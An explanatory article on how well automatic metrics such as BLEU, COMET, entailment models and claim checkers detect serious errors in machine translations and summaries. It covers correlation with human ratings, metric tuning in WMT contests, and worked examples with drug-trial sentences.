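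*ACES* gives no separate score for modality. It averages the modality set with several others, including those on ambiguous words, literal translations of idioms and changes of word order that alter the meaning. Across these 10,489 pairs, BLEU got 37% right, chrF 58%, BERTScore 68%, BLEURT 70%, COMET-22 77% and COMETKiwi 82%. The three best of these metrics were all trained on human ratings. The results for modality alone could be much better or worse than these averages.

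This is also an easier test than scoring real summaries, because the good and incorrect translations share all their other words. In a real summary, the accurate version may be the one that is paraphrased, as with the drug sentences.

### Widening a claim

A text can also exaggerate by dropping the limits on a claim. Shortening "the drug may reduce deaths in older patients" to "the drug may reduce deaths" extends the benefit to everyone. Against the original, the short version scores 0.77 on ROUGE-1, while the faithful paraphrase "this medicine could lower mortality among the elderly" scores 0.125. BERTScore would probably also rank the short version higher. If each repeated word scored 0.95, each missing word 0.80 and each word of the paraphrase 0.85, the short version would score 0.92 and the paraphrase 0.85.

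Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often language models do this. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and 100 full medical articles. Two experts checked whether each text's conclusions were broad in any of three ways:

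- It describes a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reports a result in the present tense, so that it seems to apply beyond the people studied.
- It recommends an action. For example, one abstract supported the use of the Mediterranean diet, and the summary said that the diet "should be considered".

An independent researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, repeated the check on 100 of them and largely agreed.

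The table shows what percentage of the summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. Only 20% of the original abstracts had one. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
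| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but they did not test this. Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

They also compared summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which covers medical research for doctors. The models' odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' odds. This is a ratio of odds, not of rates. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 55% of the models' summaries would.

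These rates depend on a strict definition of broadening, which includes changing "was associated with" to "is associated with", although many readers would accept that change. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the original text had made the broader claims, not whether the evidence supported them. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. But most of the errors were broadenings. With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions of 71 medical abstracts and narrowed those of two.

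Some of the changes were clearly serious. One trial found that a weekly dose of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's output described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It left out the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the word "safe".

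Like Sim and colleagues, Peters and Chin-Yee studied summaries and not metrics, but their findings show what a metric would have to detect. One of their examples is a 23-word sentence about weight-loss surgery. A copy that changed only "was" to "is" would have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.96. Dropping "26 weeks" from the dulaglutide result lowers recall, but so does dropping anything else, and every summary has to drop something. A score that treats all content alike doesn't show whether a summary left out a necessary limit or a detail it can do without.

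The reference can also exaggerate. Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% already had a broad conclusion. Restoring the proper limits would lower a candidate's score against such a reference.

### Weighting facts by importance

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the *Pyramid method* in 2004 as a way to score which content a summary selects. It has four steps:

1. Several people summarize the same material.
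2. Annotators split the summaries into facts and group the facts that mean the same, whatever their wording.
3. Each fact gets a weight equal to the number of human summaries that include it.
4. The candidate's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total that any summary with the same number of facts could reach.

The name comes from the shape of the result, which has a few facts at the top that nearly everyone includes and many at the bottom that only one person includes. Suppose five people summarize the video of the accident.

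| Fact | Summaries that include it |
|---|---|
| The car hits the pedestrian | 5 |
| The pedestrian steps into the road | 4 |
| The car approaches a junction | 3 |
| The car turns | 3 |
| The pedestrian falls | 3 |
| The pedestrian gets up | 2 |
| The pedestrian walks over to the driver | 2 |
| The car is red | 1 |

The weights add up to 23, and the best possible summary with seven facts has a weight of 22. A candidate that omits only the colour scores 22/22, or 1. One that omits only the collision scores 18/22, or 0.82. With equal weights, both would get 0.88. The Pyramid method ranks the two correctly, but 0.82 still looks like a good score. No fact can weigh more than the number of people who wrote summaries, so many minor facts can together outweigh the main one.

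BERTScore can weight tokens by IDF, which needs no extra human work but measures only how rare a word is. If "hit" appears in one reference sentence in 20 and "red" in one in 50, their weights are 3.0 and 3.9. Leaving out the colour would then lower the score more than leaving out the collision.

Another approach is to weight the errors. MQM weights them by severity, and the overall score in *ACES* weights them by category. *ACES* gives missing text and mistranslations a weight of 5, text left in the source language a weight of 1, and punctuation a weight of 0.1. Because all missing text has the same weight, a missing main finding counts the same as a missing aside.

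A *rubric* is a list of points that an evaluator checks one by one. Some points can be compulsory, so that a summary of the accident fails if it leaves out the collision, however good the rest is. Beauchemin and colleagues used a related rule for simplified insurance contracts. Their annotators first decided whether a simplified sentence was accurate, imprecise or completely wrong, which limited its score to 7–10, 2–6 or 1, regardless of how many details were right. They then took one point off the top of that range for each error, such as leaving out the maximum amount the insurer will pay.

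### Who decides what is central?

One objection to all these weights is that people disagree about what matters. The five law students who rated the contracts for Beauchemin and colleagues gave the same score only 26% of the time. Their agreement on whether a simplification preserved the legal meaning was 0.10 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If experts agree so little about a single sentence, a table of weights for a whole article may just reflect the preferences of whoever chose them.

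Some of that disagreement was about how strict to be. Two of the students gave the lowest score much more often than the other three. None of the five could see the rest of the contract, so each had to guess the context.

Weighting facts also doesn't require people to agree on a full ranking. The Pyramid method uses their disagreement by giving a middling weight to facts that only some people include. A rubric needs agreement only on the few points the text would be useless without. People might disagree about whether to mention that the pedestrian walked over to the driver, but few would probably leave out the collision. Giving every fact the same weight is also a judgment about importance, and a less plausible one than almost any alternative.

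The purpose of the summary still has to be stated, because an accident investigator and an animator studying the same clip would want different summaries, and weights made for one would mislead the other.

A more serious problem with the Pyramid method is that it measures how many people mention a fact, which is not always how much the fact matters. Suppose only one of five people summarizing a drug trial mentions that the drug is dangerous for patients with kidney disease. The warning gets a weight of 1, the same as the colour of the car. An expert could make the warning a required point in a rubric, but would have to think of it in advance and choose the required points again for every new text. Checking only the claims that a summary makes would not catch the missing warning.

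## How can a metric agree with human ratings and still miss these errors?

Developers usually defend a metric by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. This correlation measures agreement over a whole collection of texts. If serious errors are rare, a metric can miss every one that people notice, such as a reversed claim or a tenfold dose, and still agree closely with people overall.

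### A small model

Most of the figures below are *Pearson correlations*, which are 1 when metric scores and human ratings rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

Suppose translations vary in general quality, Q, with a variance of 1. Each translation also has a probability p of containing a serious error, whatever its Q. Raters notice the error and take off d points, so the human rating is H = Q − dE, where E is 1 if there is an error and 0 if there isn't. The metric measures Q perfectly and ignores errors, so its score is M = Q.

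The errors add d²p(1 − p) to the variance of the human ratings. The covariance of M and H is 1, because the errors are independent of quality. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation = 1 / √(1 + d²p(1 − p))

| Share of translations with a serious error | Penalty d | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 3 | 0.96 |
| 2% | 3 | 0.92 |
| 2% | 5 | 0.82 |
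| 10% | 3 | 0.74 |

If quality follows a bell curve, a penalty of 3 moves an average translation below about 99.9% of the error-free ones. Yet when one translation in fifty has such an error, the metric's correlation with human ratings is still 0.92, which most researchers would call excellent.

A second metric catches every serious error but measures general quality less precisely, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5. Its correlation with the human ratings is 0.91, so a contest that ranked metrics by correlation would put it slightly behind the metric that misses every serious error.

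The model leaves out two things. Real metrics catch some errors, and bad translations probably contain more serious errors than good ones. The second would raise the first metric's correlation, because low general quality would then partly predict an error.

The correlation also depends on which texts the researchers choose, even when the metric stays the same. In the 2% example, the correlation rises from 0.92 to 0.98 if the standard deviation of general quality is 2 instead of 1. If the translations are all about equally good, so that the standard deviation is 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.77.

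### What averaging hides

System-level correlations look even better, because averaging over a test set shrinks the effect of rare errors. Suppose the average quality of the competing systems has a standard deviation of 0.3, and their rates of serious error have a standard deviation of one percentage point. With a penalty of 3 for each serious error, the differences in error rate move the average human ratings by only about 0.03, and a metric that misses these errors entirely can still have a correlation of 0.995 with human ratings across systems.

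Averaging human ratings also hides rare serious errors. A system that makes a serious error in 2% of its translations loses 0.06 points on average, so it outranks an error-free system whose general quality is 0.07 points lower. A metric that matched the human averages perfectly would give the same ranking.

*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) compared the levels directly by collecting 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. Reiter treated BLEU like a *surrogate endpoint* in medicine, such as the amount of virus in an AIDS patient's blood, which is useful only if it reliably predicts longer or better life. He therefore took his thresholds from a German institute that assesses medical treatments. A correlation of at least 0.85 counted as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and 0 to 0.70 as low.

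BLEU's correlation with human ratings was mostly medium or high only when it scored whole machine translation systems. The correlation was poor for single translated texts, and for other kinds of generated text, such as descriptions written from data, it was poor for both whole systems and single texts.

Even for whole translation systems, BLEU's correlation with human rankings varied widely. Across every WMT event from 2007 to 2016, its correlation for news translation ranged from 0.12 to 0.90 from German into English and from −0.43 to 0.83 from English into German. The events used two kinds of correlation, which explains part of the spread, but the seven that used the same kind still covered the full range into German. Reiter concluded that nobody can safely predict how well BLEU will work in a new setting.

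He also asked what the human evaluations measured. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task using the output, and all the correlations it found were low or negative. None measured effects on real users. A correlation with ratings is therefore evidence that a metric matches raters' opinions, which may differ from how useful the text is to people who act on it.

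### A few very bad systems

One bad system can create a high correlation by itself. For example, if five systems have human scores of 30, 70, 71, 72 and 73, and metric scores of 20, 41, 40, 41 and 40, the correlation is 0.995. Without the first system it is −0.45, so among the four systems that anyone would consider using, the metric tends to give slightly higher scores to the worse ones.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, looked for this effect in the 2019 WMT contest. They called a system an outlier if its human score was unusually far from the median of its group. Two of the 22 English-to-German systems were outliers.

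| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| chrF | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| YiSi-1 (embedding) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| ESIM (trained) | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 (embedding, compares with the source) | 0.92 | −0.01 |

BLEU looks almost as good as the newer metrics when all the systems are included, but clearly worse when the outliers are removed. For English to Kazakh, removing them lowered BLEU's correlation with human ratings from 0.85 to 0.58. YiSi-2 had no relationship with human judgment beyond separating out the worst systems.

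Outliers can also lower a correlation, as the human-assisted entry in the 2005 evaluation did for BLEU. In the 2019 Gujarati-to-English data, most metrics scored a poor system too highly, and removing it raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend publishing correlations with and without outliers.

The organisers of the 2019 contest noticed that correlations with human scores often collapsed when they kept only the best few systems, which suggested that metrics fail on good translations. Mathur and colleagues tested this by calculating the correlation for every group of four neighbouring systems. The results varied widely at every level of quality. For German to English, BLEU matched human scores perfectly for the systems ranked second to fifth but had a correlation of −1 for the top four. Four similar systems are too few to show anything about a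 metric. They are hard to rank because they are close in quality, as in the model when general quality varies little.

Developers mostly compare two similar systems, often an old version and a new one. Mathur and colleagues checked 1,362 such pairs from the contest. When BLEU showed no significant difference between two systems, people judged one of them better in half of the pairs. When BLEU showed a significant difference of up to three points, people found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Papers typically report gains of one or two points, which fall within that range.

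The other metrics made fewer mistakes, but more than half of each metric's mistakes were common to all five that the researchers compared. Agreement among several metrics is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

### References that reward stiff translations

A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on the references. Human translators often keep the word order and sentence structure of the source, which makes their translations less natural than ordinary writing. If the references are in this style, which linguists call *translationese*, a metric gives higher scores to systems that write the same way.

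*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* tested this with three English-to-German systems. One was trained only on human translations. The other two also used extra German text to make their output more natural. One of them did this through *back-translation*, which means training on German text paired with its machine translation into English, and the other by rewriting its output afterwards. People rated from 0 to 100 how well each translation expressed the source. The researchers calculated BLEU against the standard references and against references that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible.

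| | Human translations only | Automatic rewriting | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the standard references, BLEU gave its highest score to the system that people rated lowest. With the paraphrased references, it ranked the systems in the same order as people did, though the differences are small. The paper asks whether earlier researchers abandoned good ideas because BLEU scores fell.

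The matched word sequences help explain the result. For the contest's best system, the four-token sequence that most often matched the standard references was the German for ", he said." (punctuation included), which matched 28 times. The most frequent matches with the paraphrased references included the place name "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake". Paraphrasing removed many of the easy matches on stock phrases, so names and numbers made up more of the remaining matches.

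Across all 22 systems in the contest, paraphrasing the references raised BLEU's agreement with human ratings from 0.72 to 0.79 on Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of systems the two rankings put in the same order. BERTScore's agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so embedding metrics have a milder form of the same problem. But paraphrased references, like extra ones, do little to help BLEU catch a wrong "not".

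### Two qualities in one rating

A human rating usually combines *adequacy*, how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source, with *fluency*, how natural and grammatical it is. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) separated the two by adding up the points each system lost for adequacy and for fluency in five sets of MQM ratings from the 2023 and 2024 WMT contests.

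The two totals ranked the systems differently in 26% to 33% of pairs, depending on the set. In the remaining pairs, about 70% of the total, one system was better on both counts, so a metric could get these right by measuring only fluency. The researchers trained such a metric, FluencyX, which reads only the candidate and learns only from fluency errors. It picked the better system in 84% of these pairs, compared with 90% for COMET-22 and 74% for BLEU.

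These human ratings rewarded accuracy over smooth writing. When adequacy and fluency disagreed, the overall human score followed adequacy in 86% of pairs, compared with 71% for BLEU, 67% for COMET-22 and 64% for MetricX-24.

This is more favorable to metrics than the sentinel results were, but it doesn't show that they catch serious errors. A system's adequacy total includes many small inaccuracies as well as the occasional reversed claim, so a metric can track the total and still miss the reversals.

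As Shayegh and Kazemi also found, the balance between adequacy and fluency affects which metric wins, and recent contests have mostly favoured metrics that lean towards adequacy. Shayegh and colleagues corrected for this by building artificial systems from the existing translations. One always used the most adequate translation of each passage, another the second most adequate, and so on, and they did the same for fluency. Replacing the real systems with these changed the ranking of the same 13 metrics. A large version of COMETKiwi fell from first to seventh, and a version of MetricX that the team had trained rose from seventh to third.

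### Tuning a system to the metric

Correlation studies usually examine finished systems. When developers use a metric to build a system, the metric's scores can stop agreeing with human ratings. One common method is *re-ranking*, in which a system generates many translations of a sentence and keeps the one that the metric scores highest.

In a variant of the model, the metric's score is M = Q + B, where Q is the quality that people care about and B is something that raises only the metric's score, such as a resemblance to translationese. If Q and B are independent and each has a variance of 1, the metric's correlation with quality is 0.71.

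System X generates 100 translations of each sentence and keeps the one with the highest M. If Q and B follow bell curves, this raises the average M by about 3.5 points. Half of the gain is B, and the other half, about 1.8 points, is real quality (Q) that readers benefit from. System Y doesn't re-rank, but improves quality by 2 points. The metric therefore ranks X above Y, by 3.5 to 2, while people prefer Y, by 2 to 1.8.

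Re-ranking did improve X, but it is a mistake to compare the re-ranked system's score with that of a system that never used the metric. Re-ranking can also increase the errors that a metric overlooks. For example, choosing translations with COMET raised the share of wrong numbers.

*Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of the same English-to-German system. The researchers made each design choice for one version by its BLEU score against standard references, and for the other by its BLEU score against paraphrased references. Professional linguists compared the two versions on 1,000 sentences from a test set that had not been used to tune either version.

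| | Tuned on standard references | Tuned on paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, standard references | 45.0 | 39.8 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| Human rating of quality (6 is perfect) | 4.27 | 4.72 |
| Share of sentences where linguists found it more fluent | 27.2% | 63.8% |

The first version scores 5.2 BLEU points higher on standard references, normally enough to judge it better, yet people rated it clearly lower. Part of the lead came from combining the predictions of four models, which added 1.9 points on the full test set with standard references but lost 0.3 with paraphrased ones. Freitag and colleagues suspect that combining models favours common, average wording, because it promotes phrases that all the models agree on. People rated only the finished systems, so this explanation of a single step is a guess.

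The better system was also tuned on BLEU, but with different references, so tuning on a metric is not always harmful. However, neither system's score on the references used to tune it showed how far apart people would rate the two.

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warns that its ranking, which combines three trained metrics with two LLM judges for most language pairs, may favour systems that used re-ranking. Some teams had used the contest organisers' judging method directly as a reward in their own systems.

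The human results confirmed the warning. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair except one, but people placed it considerably below the top systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall and won in 14 language pairs. The scores for English to Egyptian Arabic in the preliminary ranking show where Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic lead came from. Higher is better in every row except the last.

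| Scorer | Type | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi-XL | trained | 0.658 | 0.552 |
| XCOMET-XL | trained | 0.388 | 0.267 |
| MetricX-24 | trained | −5.7 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 75.0 | 84.5 |
| Command A | LLM judge | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| Combined rank (1 is best) | | 1.0 | 5.6 |

All three trained metrics scored the smaller system above Gemini, while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher. For Bhojpuri, where the organisers used only chrF++, Shy-hunyuan-MT came 21st out of 35. That result fits a system tuned on trained metrics, though a small model may also be weak in Bhojpuri. Combining five scorers didn't correct the problem because, as the organisers noted, the trained metrics tend to agree with one another.

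### Using a metric to save human work

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, judge a metric by how many human ratings it saves, rather than by whether it can replace people.

Their method compares two systems, A and B. The metric scores every translation, and people rate a small sample. Suppose A leads B by 4 points on the metric across the 800 passages that nobody has rated. On the 100 rated passages, A leads by 3 points on the metric but by only 1 in the human ratings. The metric has therefore overstated A's lead by 2 points, and the corrected estimate is 4 − 2 = 2 points. The full method also multiplies the metric's scores by a factor that makes the estimate as precise as possible.

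If there are many more unrated passages than rated ones, a metric can save about r² of the human ratings needed for the same precision, where r is the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human score differences for the two systems. A correlation of 0.63 saves about 40% of the ratings. A correlation of −0.63 saves just as many because r is squared, so the share saved doesn't show whether a metric agrees with people.

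Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of WMT data from 2022 to 2024. Without human ratings, 95% confidence intervals from the LLM judge GEMBA contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

In the first model above, the metric that ignored every serious error had a correlation of 0.92, so using it would cut the number of human ratings needed by about 85%. This is legitimate because the remaining ratings account for the errors. But a small sample may contain none of them. If 2% of translations have a serious error, there is a 20% chance that 80 rated translations include none. The method gives the right answer on average over many samples, but any one comparison can miss the errors entirely.

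### When correlation is enough

A contest organiser could reply that correlation is still a fair test of whether a metric ranks systems well, since designers built these metrics for that purpose and most users care about average quality. Some systems really are very bad, and a metric that failed to rank them last would be useless.

This is a good defence when the differences between systems are large and nobody has tuned a system to the metric. Reiter supports using BLEU during development to "weed out bad ideas from good ideas", a phrase he takes from BLEU's inventors. According to Oliva and colleagues, a 2017 study by Novikova and colleagues found that word-overlap metrics could identify poor systems but were weak at separating medium ones from good ones. If a change lowers a system's score by ten points, the developer can reasonably drop it without asking anyone to read the output.

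Correlation with human ratings is also enough for choosing which systems people should evaluate. The 2025 WMT organisers couldn't have people evaluate every system, so they used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 for each language pair. An inflated score wastes one of those places, and the human ratings then correct it.

The evidence is too weak to choose between two strong systems or to claim progress from a gain of one or two BLEU points. Mathur and colleagues recommend replacing BLEU with metrics such as chrF or YiSi-1 and confirming small gains with human evaluation. If developers have used a metric for tuning or re-ranking, its scores for the resulting system should be checked against new human ratings before anyone relies on them.

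Correlation also doesn't help in deciding whether to release a single text. A hospital checking one leaflet needs to know how often the metric lowers its score when a dose is wrong. In the model, the metric never does, yet the correlation is still 0.92.

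## What catches the errors that similarity scores miss?

Before a hospital releases a leaflet, it has to know whether its sources support every statement in the text. Four kinds of method address this more directly than a similarity score does. Entailment models estimate whether one text implies another. Question-answering metrics answer the same questions from two texts and compare the answers. Claim checkers split a text into single statements and test each one. LLM judges rate a text or list its errors. All four can compare a generated text with its source, so they don't depend on the wording of a reference text.

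Newer language models still need such checks. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, which was released in April 2025.

### Entailment models

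An entailment model takes two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (*neutral*). The three probabilities add up to 1. Developers train these models on large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled.

The drug sentences are short enough to label by hand. The reference is "the drug may reduce deaths in older patients", and in the table, "the elderly" means the same people as "older patients".

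| Candidate | Does the reference entail it? | Does it entail the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| this medicine could lower mortality among the elderly | yes | yes |
| the drug may not reduce deaths in older patients | no | no |
| the drug will reduce deaths in older patients | no | yes |
| the drug may reduce deaths in younger patients | no | no |

The reference entails the paraphrase but not the other three sentences, so a perfect entailment model that checks in this direction would get all three contrast pairs right. Checking whether the candidate entails the reference would also accept the sentence with "will", because anything that will happen may happen.

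Which probability a metric uses also matters. The sentences with "will" and "younger" go beyond the reference without contradicting it, so a metric that penalized only contradictions would pass both. In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) tried 15 ways of turning the three probabilities into a score. The formula that worked best on their data for checking summaries against their sources used only the probability of contradiction. It could easily miss the kind of exaggeration that Peters and Chin-Yee found in summaries of medical research.

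Dropping the age limit is harder to catch. If the drug may reduce deaths in older patients, then strictly speaking it may reduce deaths, so a model could accept the shorter sentence even though it suggests a benefit for everyone. Checking entailment in both directions would catch the change, because the shorter sentence does not entail the reference. But this works only if the two texts should have the same content. A summary never entails its whole source, so the check can only test whether the source entails the summary, and that can't detect omissions.

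Chen and Eger tested entailment on translations with nine kinds of meaning error, such as a negated verb or a changed number. They inserted each error into a copy of the reference, then checked whether a metric scored a paraphrase above the altered copy. The table also shows how well each metric's scores correlated with human ratings of single translations.

| Metric | Paraphrase scored higher (%) | Correlation with human ratings |
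|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 27 | 0.38 |
| BERTScore | 61 | 0.62 |
| COMET | 67 | 0.68 |
| BLEURT | 80 | 0.71 |
| Entailment model (RoBERTa) | 92 | 0.45 |

The entailment model was best at the contrast pairs but agreed with human ratings much less than BERTScore did. One reason may be that it was close to guessing on errors of fluency, such as misspellings. Another may be that it can't separate a translation with one small slip from one with ten, as human raters do, because neither entails the reference. Chen and Eger got better results with a weighted average of the two types of metric. Giving entailment a weight of 20% to 30% improved the average correlation by 5% to 6% and the accuracy on contrast pairs by 14% to 16%.

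### Splitting a document for an entailment model

Entailment models learn mostly from single sentences, and early attempts to give them a whole article and its summary did little better than guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, made the method work by comparing sentences:

1. Split the article and the summary into sentences.
2. Estimate the probability that each article sentence entails each summary sentence.
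3. For each summary sentence, keep the highest of these probabilities.
4. Average the results.

In one example, the highest entailment probabilities for the three sentences of a summary are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to a score of 0.67. The third sentence has no support in the article. When the same model received the whole article and summary at once, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91.

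The average sentence score still hides an error in a longer text. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the average is 0.89. Using the lowest score instead would expose the bad sentence, but then a single model mistake can fail a good text. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, a correct 20-sentence leaflet has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

SummaC's results depended heavily on how the researchers split the texts. One entailment model had a *balanced accuracy* of 56.4% when it compared whole texts. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good summaries that the method accepts and the share of bad ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. Comparing single summary sentences with pairs of article sentences raised it to 71.2%. A model with more varied training data stayed between 68.4% and 73.1% for every way of splitting.

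Splitting text too finely also causes errors. Suppose one sentence of a report says that 400 patients took a drug and the next says that it halved their risk of a stroke. Neither sentence alone entails "the drug halved the risk of a stroke in 400 patients". The best version of SummaC, which learned how to combine the probabilities, scored 74.4% across six collections of summaries, a record in 2021, but it still got about one decision in four wrong.

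AlignScore (2023) splits the source into blocks of about 350 tokens and compares each sentence of the candidate with each block. It can therefore combine facts from sentences in the same block, but not from different blocks. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, found mistakes in its scores. One source says that Napoleon married Marie Louise, and AlignScore gave a claim about "Mari Louze" 0.965 out of 1. Another source gives the height of some mountains as "about 2,000 ft". A claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.981, and the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.021.

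Wang and colleagues trained a new model on cleaner data that included altered names and numbers. It gave the misspelt name a score of 0.438 and "2000 ft" a score of 0.862. COMET was also weak on names and numbers, so they still need testing when the method changes.

### Asking questions of both texts

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, started from the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give similar answers to the same questions. The metrics that followed work in much the same way:

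1. A program picks out the names and noun phrases in the summary.
2. A language model writes a question for each one, with that phrase as the answer.
3. Another model answers the question using only the source.
4. The metric compares each pair of answers and averages the results.

*QuestEval* (2021) lets the answering model mark a question as unanswerable, which is a sign that the summary contains something the source does not. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) improved on earlier question-answering metrics by an average of 14% by choosing better components. Combining question answering with entailment improved results further, so each method catches some errors that the other misses.

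The method can miss the exaggeration in "the drug will reduce deaths in older patients" because the answers to its questions are the phrases "the drug", "deaths" and "older patients", never the verb. If a program asked "What will reduce deaths in older patients?", a model reading the reference would probably answer "the drug". The other two answers would match as well, so the sentence could get full marks. The sentence about younger patients is easier to catch, because a model reading the reference would answer "older patients" when asked who may benefit.

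Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that roughly a quarter of the wrong words in three sets of summaries lay outside the names and noun phrases that question-answering metrics check. A deeper problem they found is that the questions come from the summary and so often repeat its errors. In one example, a summary correctly says that someone collects matchbox labels but adds "for the past 15 years", which is not in the source. The question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" has no answer in the source, so the metric marks the correct phrase "matchbox labels" as wrong.

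For faulty one-sentence news summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained invented material from the summary. Using questions written by people did not solve the problem. A much simpler program, which checks whether each noun, number, adjective and pronoun in the summary appears in the source, located errors better than both question-answering metrics on all three datasets.

The metrics were still fairly good at detecting whether a summary contained an error somewhere. They may therefore be useful for rejecting a summary, but their explanations are unreliable. The metrics are also slow. In Laban and colleagues' test, question-answering metrics processed 20 to 40 documents a minute and SummaC about 430.

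### Checking one claim at a time

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. A language model splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against a trusted text. The score is the share of facts that the trusted text supports. Here are the drug sentences, split by hand into a claim about the effect and a claim about the patients, and checked against the reference.

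| Candidate | Claim about the effect | Claim about the patients | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| this medicine could lower mortality among the elderly | supported | supported | 1 |
| the drug may not reduce deaths in older patients | unsupported | supported | 0.5 |
| the drug will reduce deaths in older patients | unsupported | supported | 0.5 |
| the drug may reduce deaths in younger patients | supported | unsupported | 0.5 |

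The method ranks the paraphrase first, and the list of failed claims shows what is wrong with each of the three distorted sentences. The score is less informative. If each distorted sentence counted as a single claim, all three would score 0, while a text with one false claim out of twenty would score 0.95. A hospital should therefore read the failed claims and ignore the average.

Splitting can also change what a sentence claims. "The drug is safe, except for people with kidney disease" could become "the drug is safe", which the source does not support, so the checker would reject a correct sentence. Splitting can let errors through too. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, describe a summary that says the police investigated Amazon for a month, when the source says they investigated Philips. The claim "the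 investigation lasted a month" passes, although it is about the wrong company.

A claim checker tests only what the candidate says, so a summary of the car accident that leaves out the collision can score 1. To find omissions, a developer has to split the reference into claims and look for each one in the candidate. The missing claims then need weights, as in the Pyramid method.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues compared claim splitting with prompting a model to reason and then list all the errors in a summary. They used four models from 2024 and 1,265 summaries with errors marked by experts. Averaged over the models, the F1 score was 0.55 with splitting and 0.60 without it. Most of the difference came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 0.42 with splitting and 0.57 without. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the two methods were within 0.01 of each other.

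The newest evidence is also mixed. Hobbs and Hinson's checker, GauntletScore, breaks a claim into parts, has more than one model check each part, and counts evidence against the claim only if two models agree. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document, it had a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard.

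GauntletScore's clearest gain was on news summaries of several sentences, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries. Two cheaper commercial models that read each summary whole caught 21 and 19. Eight of the checker's 15 extra correct decisions over the better of the two came from reading a summary one sentence at a time. A more expensive model reading whole summaries did almost as well as the full checker, with a balanced accuracy of 75.0% against 77.1% on a sample. Much of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model that GauntletScore consults when the cheaper ones give no clear answer. Hobbs and Hinson also sell the checker and don't name the models it uses.

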